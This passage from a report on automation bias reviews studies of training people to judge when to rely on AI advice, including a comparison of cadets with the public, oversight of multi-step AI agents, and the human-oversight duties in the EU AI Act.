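A skill counted as worth warning users about if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so even a user who learned that warning perfectly would be unprepared for almost nine-tenths of its errors. Both models are old, but the problem is likely to grow as models improve, because rarer and more scattered errors are harder to summarise in a lesson.

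### One habit, two results

Suppose the plant gives the operator a language-model assistant that can read maintenance records. The assistant reports that a contractor replaced the bearing in pump B in March and cites a work order. The operator learned in the simulator to compare reports with readings, so she opens the work order and finds that it concerns pump A. Her habit still works with the assistant because the work order is independent of it.

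The assistant then predicts that pump A can run safely for another six months. No gauge shows how long a pump will last, so she asks for the reasons and gets a fluent account of vibration trends and past loads. She may feel that this account verifies the prediction, but the same system produced both, and it can explain a wrong prediction just as fluently.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows the difference. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time. Let a be the share of right outputs that pass a check, and b the share of wrong outputs that pass it:

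probability that an output is right after passing = 0.9a ÷ (0.9a + 0.1b)

In this invented example, a work order matches 98% of correct statements and 5% of incorrect ones. The operator finds the assistant's explanations convincing for 95% of correct predictions and 90% of incorrect ones.

| Check | Probability of being right if the output passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Work order | 99.4% | 15.9% |
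| Assistant's own explanation | 90.5% | 81.8% |

The explanation barely helps her check the prediction, even if she reads it carefully. A recent inspection of the pump would help, but if there isn't one, she should treat the prediction as unverified.

Experiments with explanations give mixed results. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists in which heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong. But they also cite an experiment with mazes in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions, such as when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. An explanation that refers the operator to a particular vibration record is easy to use because she can open the record.

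### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), by Mozannar and colleagues, describes a way to train people on a particular AI before they use it. An algorithm compares the AI's past performance with people's and looks for groups of similar cases in which one clearly does better. A language model then describes each group.

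Trainees first practise the task alone and read a card that summarises the AI's abilities. When the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, the card said that the AI was 78% accurate and people were 72% accurate. It also listed the AI's accuracy by kind of image, including 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. In each lesson, trainees decide a case with the AI's answer available, then learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read a general rule about when to use the AI on such cases, with more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

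Stringham and colleagues describe training that combines practice and feedback with a little conceptual teaching. It aims for appropriate reliance by teaching people rules for when to rely on the AI and when not to. They report that it made people more accurate on an image task, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions.

Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may realise that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's errors.

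The participants saw the same questions both times, in a session of at most 75 minutes, and there was no untrained group, so the repetition may explain some of the improvement. The lessons also made participants less accurate on some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting the model's performance rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. An operator who remembers all of the training could likewise apply the wrong lesson to an AI.

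Teaching people general facts about AI has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance and, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, led students to ignore correct advice more often.

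Telling people to be suspicious can also backfire. TRR 318, a research project based at Paderborn University, reports two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A longer, two-hour session did better in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which compared 76 pupils who had taken the AI-literacy session with 40 who had not. On a science task, the trained pupils accepted fewer vaguely worded prompts, and when they did accept one, they asked more follow-up questions. They were also better at judging the AI's answers, but mainly when the prompt was clear. These results are encouraging about how the pupils worked with the AI, but they are weaker evidence that the pupils would catch a confident error.

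People's self-rated AI literacy may be a poor guide to how they will rely on AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), computer science students' self-reported literacy did not correlate with their patterns of reliance.

Romeo and Conti recommend guided training that shows people both right and wrong outputs before they start using a system. This training is untested, but one experiment in their review suggests that the order matters. People who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Feedback on trust is not a reliable substitute for such training, since it did not help 160 undergraduates managing simulated uncrewed vehicles.

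No published experiment appears to have trained people to judge when to rely on a language model and then retested them months later, measuring their errors both when its advice was right and when it was wrong.

### West Point cadets and the public

Military training might protect people more broadly than a short lesson does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and their teaching includes AI.

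Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. The results below are for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture.

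| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as equal reluctance to accept right advice, but the counts do not support this. Only about half of the cadets' 516 trials can have included right advice, and in 229 of those the cadets did not switch answers. If they had rejected the advice in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten trials with right advice, yet they averaged 77% correct in practice. The 229 trials probably include many in which the cadets already agreed with the AI. The study is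 therefore better evidence about wrong advice than about appropriate reliance.

The comparison is also weak evidence that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and were better at the task. The public averaged 52% in practice, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

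At most, the experiment suggests that some mixture of selection, skill and general education can protect people on a task they have just learned. It did not measure omission errors or retention.

### From one recommendation to many actions

A person who judges recommendations sees each one before anything happens, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions between requests for approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. The overseer makes a commission error if she approves a wrong action, and an omission error if she misses a wrong action that the agent took without asking.

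Even a perfectly retained habit of checking may not be enough. If each action has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that at least one of n actions is wrong is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system takes 200 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 87%. An overseer who has time to check 20 actions chosen at random has a 10% chance of checking any particular wrong one. She would do better to focus on actions that are hard to reverse, but a course on judging single recommendations would not have taught her how to pick them.

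Real errors are not independent either. If the agent misidentifies a pump at the start, it may then order the right part for the wrong pump, schedule the repair and update the records. The later steps would be consistent, so a supervisor who compared them would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have to check a source that the agent did not write, such as the pump's readings.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether practice with wrong recommendations makes people better at overseeing AI agents. Such an experiment would need some long tasks in which the agent makes no mistakes, to identify overseers who stop it all the time.

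### Models that change before the follow-up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model on its capability index had kept its place for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. The 12-week follow-ups in the experiments with games are longer than a model typically stayed in the lead.

A new AI model can take the lead without any workplace changing the system it uses. A hospital may keep the same version for years, particularly if a regulator has to approve changes. But researchers also switch versions between studies. Qazi and colleagues' two trials with doctors used different versions of ChatGPT, so even these trials do not measure reliance on the same model.

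If a system does change between training and follow-up, a poor result could mean that people forgot the training or that it did not suit the new version. A researcher can separate the two by saving outputs from the old version and testing some people on each:

loss from forgetting = benefit just after training − benefit at follow-up on the old version

loss from the change = benefit at follow-up on the old version − benefit at follow-up on the new version

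If the training first reduces errors by 15 percentage points, and six months later by 10 points on the old version of the AI system and 4 on the new one, then 5 points were lost to forgetting and 6 to the change of version. A refresher on the old lessons might recover the first 5 points, but recovering the other 6 requires new material. The researcher also needs to test untrained people on both versions, because one version's errors may be easier to spot.

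Lyell and Coiera reported in a review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better model could therefore produce fewer wrong outputs while making people more likely to accept those that remain.

### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The best argument for transfer is that verification does not depend on how a system works. An operator can check an alarm panel, a diagnostic program or a chatbot against an independent source before acting, without knowing in advance how each one fails. The students who made better decisions in the motor-racing case had no lesson on engines. If people generalise trust from one AI to another, a memorable failure by one might also make them more careful with the next. Knowledge of the work itself should remain useful whenever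 the model changes, and Romeo and Conti found that professional experience and expertise were the most consistent protection against automation bias.

The experiments closest to this question found that people learn about particular failures, not about automation in general. Some of the conditions that made checking possible in the simulator are also missing when people supervise language models. Someone who still has the habit of checking may have no independent information to check against, or too many actions to check them all. When teachers have tried to make students wary of AI in general, some students have rejected good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice.

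Whether the training carries over depends largely on whether people learn to look for other evidence of a problem or only to check for the faults they saw in training. Trainers could encourage the broader habit by varying the failures and systems used in practice, but nobody has shown that this works for automation bias. For now, it is reasonable to expect some transfer to a new system in the same job when the evidence is familiar and easy to reach. We can only guess whether a course on alarms would prepare someone to oversee an AI agent.

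### What EU law requires

Employers in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to train some of these supervisors. Article 26 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, which it names explicitly.

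These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 4 is broader and has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording requires developers and users of any AI system to take measures to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission proposed softening this duty as part of the 2026 amendments, so employers should check the consolidated text.

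The Act exempts military systems. Kahn and colleagues note that a political declaration on those systems, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

None of these provisions requires proof that a supervisor has retained the skill. Unlike the rules for airline pilots and reactor operators, they set no delayed test and no interval for refresher training. A lawyer could argue that Article 26 requires staff to have the "necessary competence" whenever they are supervising, so an employer whose staff have lost it is in breach. But an employer that never tests its staff would have no way of knowing whether they had lost it. Romeo and Conti cite the legal scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who think the Act does not adequately address automation bias.
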